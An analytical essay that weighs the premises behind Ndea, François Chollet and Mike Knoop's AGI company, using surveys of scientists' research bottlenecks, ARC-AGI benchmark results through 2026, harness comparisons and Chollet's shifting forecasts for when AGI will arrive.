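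The machines could instead work on new paradigms. This suits the founders' enthusiasm for unknown fields, and it would let the machines be first into a field, as the researcher with 801 points was. But Chollet thought new paradigms also get harder to find, and that finding them takes imagination. Ndea would have to show that its method produces imagination as well as efficient learning.

Neither idea deals with the 2017 claim that the environment is the bottleneck. If that is still true, a better mind in the same laboratories would achieve fairly little. Chollet may have changed his mind, which would be reasonable given how much AI has changed since. It would be useful to know whether he has, because his old argument is one of the better objections to premise 3.

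### What holds scientists up now

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, or a little under a fifth of a 40-hour week. They put most of that time back into research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about a quarter said it had shrunk.

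About 44% of surveyed scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research over the past two years, such as experiments and data collection, according to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. Hall notes that the scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI.

This is a problem for premise 3, since many of these scientists already have more ideas than they can test. Ndea could reply that most of those ideas are mediocre and that an AGI capable of real invention would supply better ones. Codreanu and colleagues also found that scientists reported a shift towards safer questions, which suggests that AI tools may be adding the wrong kind of idea. Better ideas would help, because testing a good hypothesis needn't take longer than testing a bad one, but they would still have to wait for a laboratory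 to test them.

*When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) gives two examples of how much research AI can automate, one without laboratory work and one with it. Sakana AI's AI Scientist can go from an idea to a draft paper by itself, but it works mainly on machine learning, where every experiment is software. Google's Co-Scientist proposes biomedical hypotheses, and human experts choose which ones to test in the laboratory.

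Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analyses about 207,000 research sessions and presents scenarios, not forecasts, for how much AI could speed up discovery. In these scenarios, research output in statistics and computer science roughly doubles with AI's present abilities and rises 15- to 16-fold if AI takes over every step that is not physical, according to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026). Laboratory work limits the gains in biology and chemistry, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026).

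In the same summary, data gathering takes up 28.6% of research time across the sciences. If machines did everything else instantly and data gathering went no faster, research would go about 3.5 times as fast. That would be enough for Ndea's 50-year figure, but the 10-year figure would also require data gathering to become nearly three times as fast. This rough calculation underestimates the speedup where data are already online, and overestimates it where research involves waiting that isn't counted as working time, such as the weeks a cell culture spends in an incubator.

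Robots could take over some of the physical work, but James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automated laboratories can do only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that animal experiments are much harder to automate. Automated laboratories can also be prohibitively expensive.

Medicine has the longest waits. Amodei writes that animal experiments can take months and studies of people often take years, or even decades for long-term outcomes. He blames some of this on bureaucracy but much of it on the small benefits of many drugs. The average cancer drug extends life by only a few months, so researchers need huge trials to detect the effect. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months because they worked so well, and Amodei thinks drugs that good could typically take about a year from start to finish. He also hopes that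 AI will find early signs in the body that show whether a treatment against ageing is working. Without such signs, two consecutive trials that each follow patients for five years would use up Ndea's decade.

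## Ndea's case against relying on LLMs, and the founders' dates for AGI

In their founding statement of January 2025, Ndea's founders support premise 4, that LLMs alone will not lead to AGI, with three criticisms of deep learning. They say it cannot adapt efficiently to new tasks, reproduces only what its training data contain, and fails on open-ended problems. LLM-based systems have since improved a great deal, especially on the founders' own benchmark, so outsiders can now check some of these claims.

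Chollet had gone further in June 2024, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. He argued that OpenAI's success had led the top labs to stop publishing their best research, and that LLMs had drawn attention away from other ideas. Nobody can observe how AI would have developed without OpenAI, so the figure is more a complaint than an estimate. It also fits poorly with his later forecasts, because he has since moved his date for AGI earlier in response to an OpenAI model.

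In the same interview, Chollet said that only evidence could settle whether LLMs would master ARC-AGI, but he doubted that LLMs alone could do it and thought existing methods had reached a plateau (*On the Dwarkesh Chollet podcast*). A year later he had good evidence for part of this. GPT-4.5 was far larger than earlier models but scored only about 10% (The Decoder, *François Chollet on the end of scaling*), while people consistently score above 95%. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) wrote that large-scale pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, "has plateaued on true generalization".

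He contrasts pretraining with test-time adaptation, in which a system works out a new approach while solving the problem, for instance by writing out its reasoning, checking it and starting again. The large gains on ARC-AGI came from systems that adapt this way, so his claim about pretraining has held up fairly well. But every leading lab now also trains its models to reason, and a plateau in pretraining alone would not stop their progress.

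Chollet's explanation of why LLMs became so good at programming is more useful, because it predicts where they will struggle. In his March 2026 podcast interview, he said that coding agents, which write and run software by themselves, succeed because a computer can check their answers by testing the code. A lab can therefore let a model attempt millions of programming problems and reinforce whatever worked, without paying anyone to mark the attempts. There is no such test for whether a research question is promising. If he is right, LLMs should improve quickly wherever a machine can verify the answer, and more slowly elsewhere.

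The mathematical proofs of 2026 fit this prediction, since a computer can check a proof. But Ndea's method faces much the same limit, because a program search also needs something to check its candidates against.

*ARC Prize 2025*, which Chollet and Knoop wrote with colleagues, repeated the criticism about training data in January 2026. It describes the reasoning of frontier models as "fundamentally constrained to knowledge coverage", meaning that they reason well only about things their training covered. According to TBPN Digest's *Mike Knoop* (2025), Knoop had made a similar point the previous June, that a shortage of ideas was holding AGI back, not computing power.

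Ndea's founders acknowledge that frontier labs are also exploring program synthesis, and they give their own approach poor odds of working. Ndea describes the chance as "low, but not zero", and Chollet puts it at 10 to 15%. Both admissions weaken premise 4 as a reason to back the company. Proving that LLMs fall short would not make symbolic descent any more likely to succeed.

### ARC-AGI scores since 2024

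In December 2024, a few weeks before Ndea's launch, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1. In a statement that Willison (2024) reposted, Chollet said it had taken four years to get from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o. He called o3 a "surprising and important step-function increase" and said that all intuition about AI capabilities would need updating. However, OpenAI had trained o3 on the benchmark's public training puzzles, and a higher score of 87.5% took 172 times as much computing power.

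ARC-AGI-3, the version with unfamiliar games, appeared in March 2026. People could solve every game, while frontier models scored below 1%. The models had barely improved by May, when ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for OpenAI's model and 0.18% for Anthropic's. By July GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%, far below the GPT-5.6 family's best score of 92.5% on the older grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2.

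A gap that wide supports Ndea's view that models had learned a type of puzzle without gaining a general ability to cope with new things. But OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that the official harness handicapped the company's model by discarding its reasoning. In one game, where no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with OpenAI's harness.

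ARC Prize now reports scores from two harnesses. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other, called the provider adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories to fit the model's context window. The table gives the main scores on ARC-AGI-3.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
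| May | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (probably) |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | – | 99.1% (probably) |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The two uncertain entries come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists scores but not the harness used. Its scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon match the provider-adapter scores that Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*, so the two uncertain entries very likely come from the same setup.

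Which harness to use depends on the question. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats the rise from 7.8% to 62.7% as the fair comparison between models, since both scores come from the standard harness. For testing whether an LLM-based system can learn an unfamiliar game, the provider adapter is arguably closer to the conditions people had, because people remember what they were thinking a moment ago as they play.

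Memory also seems to have been a bigger obstacle than reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six levels of reasoning effort. With effort set to "none", Astra scored 35.2% on the standard harness and 96.7% with the provider adapter. At maximum effort, it still scored only 62.7% on the standard harness.

Smaller systems have also improved. On 4 December ARC Prize announced the results of its 2026 competition, whose winning entries anyone can download and run offline. Faisal reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25%, up from the previous year's winning score of 24.03%, and that four teams passed 85%. The research group Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, which left that contest's $700,000 grand prize unclaimed.

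Another entry raises doubts about Ndea's claim about efficiency. A neural network with 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. It was trained from scratch, not built on a pretrained LLM. Deep learning can evidently get further without vast amounts of text than Ndea's founding statement suggests, at least on puzzles like these.

### Learning a game in fewer moves than people

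For Ndea's first charge, Astra's efficiency matters more than its score. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and recorded the median number of actions among those who completed each level. With the provider adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than that median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

ARC Prize had expected the opposite, that a model might solve the games but would need much more exploration than a person. To their credit, Chollet and Knoop both reviewed the article reporting that this prediction was wrong.

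Counting actions leaves out prior knowledge, though, which Chollet's formula also counts against a system. Astra had an enormous amount of training before its first game, and ARC Prize does not discuss how much of it involved similar games. If OpenAI had generated thousands of similar games to train Astra, a low action count would partly reflect that training.

Chollet suspected labs of doing this with the earlier puzzles. A March 2026 Fast Company article, which a user copied into the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, quotes him calling their tactics "preemptive brute forcing". He expected them to do the same with ARC-AGI-3 at greater cost. Other models' scores give his suspicion some support. For example, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 in November but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

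Other tests also give conflicting measures of how large a step Astra was. According to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), the research group Epoch AI ranked it first of 268 models on an index of more than 50 benchmarks. On the independent tester Artificial Analysis's index, however, it scored 61 points, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. Its ARC-AGI-3 score was eight times Sol's, even with the standard harness. ARC-AGI-3 may measure something that the Artificial Analysis index misses, or much of the gain may be specific to this sort of game.

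The first charge now needs qualifying, even on the most sceptical reading. A system built on deep learning can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than most people, which Ndea's founding statement gave no reason to expect. The founders can still argue that the system needed far too much training to do this.

### Astra's symbolic notes

The same games also provide some of the best evidence for Ndea's view of what deep learning lacked. ARC Prize found that Astra turned each game into a compact symbolic model, with logical rules for how objects behaved and a shorthand it made up as it played. One note, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", lists, in order, changes to two of the game's mechanisms. ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models, but Astra's were more precise and denser.

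ARC Prize also tested Astra with PRO-LONG, a harness that lets a model write and run its own software. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program for finding its way around, then added one for combat and another for predicting the guards' patrols. It used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened. Another harness, Schema, has models write each game's rules as a program.

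Contestants have used code in a similar way. ARC Prize (2026) gave its first milestone prize for ARC-AGI-3 to an entry from Tufa Labs. In it, a small LLM treats each game as a coding problem, running Python, taking an action and looking at the result. The winner of the 2026 paper prize, by Alexis Fox and co-authors, lets a model use code to search a full record of what it has seen and done.

This is quite close to what Chollet recommends, since a short set of symbols that predicts the game is a short program that explains the data. But the format may account for some of the shorthand, since a model benefits from writing compactly when the harness allows only written notes. ARC Prize also says that the shorthand is less than a full programming language. And Astra may have found the rules with its neural network rather than by program search, and used the symbols only to remember them.

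If Astra does find rules by something like program search, however, then Ndea was right that AI needs it but wrong about who had to supply it, since OpenAI got there by training an LLM. Chollet could reply that premise 4 concerns LLMs *alone*, and that a model which reasons, keeps notes and writes programs is more than that. But if every success counts as program synthesis, no result from an LLM lab could count against the premise.

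To avoid this, the founders need to name something that LLM-based systems will fail to do, and they have begun to. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reports that Knoop sees invention as the main gap left after Astra. ARC Prize is designing ARC-AGI-4 to test invention and hopes to launch it in the first quarter of 2027. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has suggested another test in which a system is trained only on what people knew in 1910 to see whether it comes up with general relativity.

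Premise 4 therefore now depends mostly on Ndea's third charge, that deep learning fails on open-ended problems. ARC-AGI-3 does not settle this because, as ARC Prize notes, its games have closed-ended goals. ARC Prize also says of Astra that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It had said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not change its standard afterwards.

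The founders have a stake in these judgements, and the finding that Astra uses symbolic models supports Ndea's theory. Bias is less of a concern for the scores, because they come from games with definite outcomes.

### The dates for AGI

Ndea's launch statement gives no date for the company's own system. The dates are Chollet's forecasts of when anyone, not just Ndea, will build AGI.

In August 2025 he said he had cut his estimate of the time to AGI from about ten years to about five, or from around 2035 to around 2030. In his March 2026 podcast interview he gave 2030 or the early 2030s, and guessed that ARC Prize would be on ARC-AGI-6 or 7 by then. That guess fits the foundation's recent pace. ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, ARC-AGI-3 came out a year later, and ARC-AGI-4 is due in early 2027. At one version a year, ARC-AGI-7 would come out in 2030.

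Chollet brought his date for AGI forward again because of Astra. According to Pixel Magazine, which draws on The Decoder, he said in September that progress had been twice as fast as he had forecast. The article gives no new year for AGI. Halving the roughly four years between March 2026 and 2030 would give 2028, but Chollet's forecast may differ from this calculation.

He may have had ARC-AGI-3 itself in mind. A Hacker News commenter cited a February 2026 post in which Chollet expected models to master the benchmark in about a year. With the provider adapter, Astra mastered it a little over five months after the launch. Early success on one benchmark is modest evidence about AGI. Still, Chollet would have had little reason to change his forecast if he thought OpenAI had merely trained its model on similar games, so his revision suggests that he regards at least part of Astra's result as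 real progress.

Knoop does not appear to have given a year for AGI. The Next Web reported that he responded to Astra by saying "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". If he still thinks AGI requires new ideas, not giving a year would make sense, since it is hard to predict when somebody will have one.

In March 2026 Chollet expected AGI in about four years or somewhat more, but he gave Ndea's approach only a 10 to 15% chance of working. If he meant both, he thinks somebody else will probably build AGI first. A shorter forecast therefore doesn't mean Ndea is ahead of schedule, and it may be bad for the company, which would have less time to finish.

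### If an LLM lab gets there first

People would probably disagree about whether AGI had arrived, as they already do about whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra qualifies. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that even Greg Brockman, who believes OpenAI has reached AGI, leaves users to decide whether Astra meets the definition.

If an LLM-based system met Ndea's definition of AGI, it would serve the founders' larger goal of faster science, and Ndea could still run its "factory" for new ideas by paying to use the system. But every other company could pay for it too, and the lab that built it would have a head start. Ndea's team of 15 would need some other advantage, and the founding statement does not describe one.

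Symbolic descent might still be useful in fields where data are scarce, if it can learn from far less data. It would also produce short programs, which scientists can read and argue about in a way they can't with billions of parameters. Case and Danger also sketch ways for LLMs to turn themselves into hybrids of neural and symbolic methods. That possibility is worse for Ndea, because an LLM able to do original AI research might work out symbolic descent first.

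Ndea's argument for variety also gets weaker as LLMs improve and look less likely to stall. Chollet's revised forecast implies that he expects faster progress in the field than he did in March. Astra's success reduces how much the world would gain if Ndea's method worked, though it does not make the method less likely to work.
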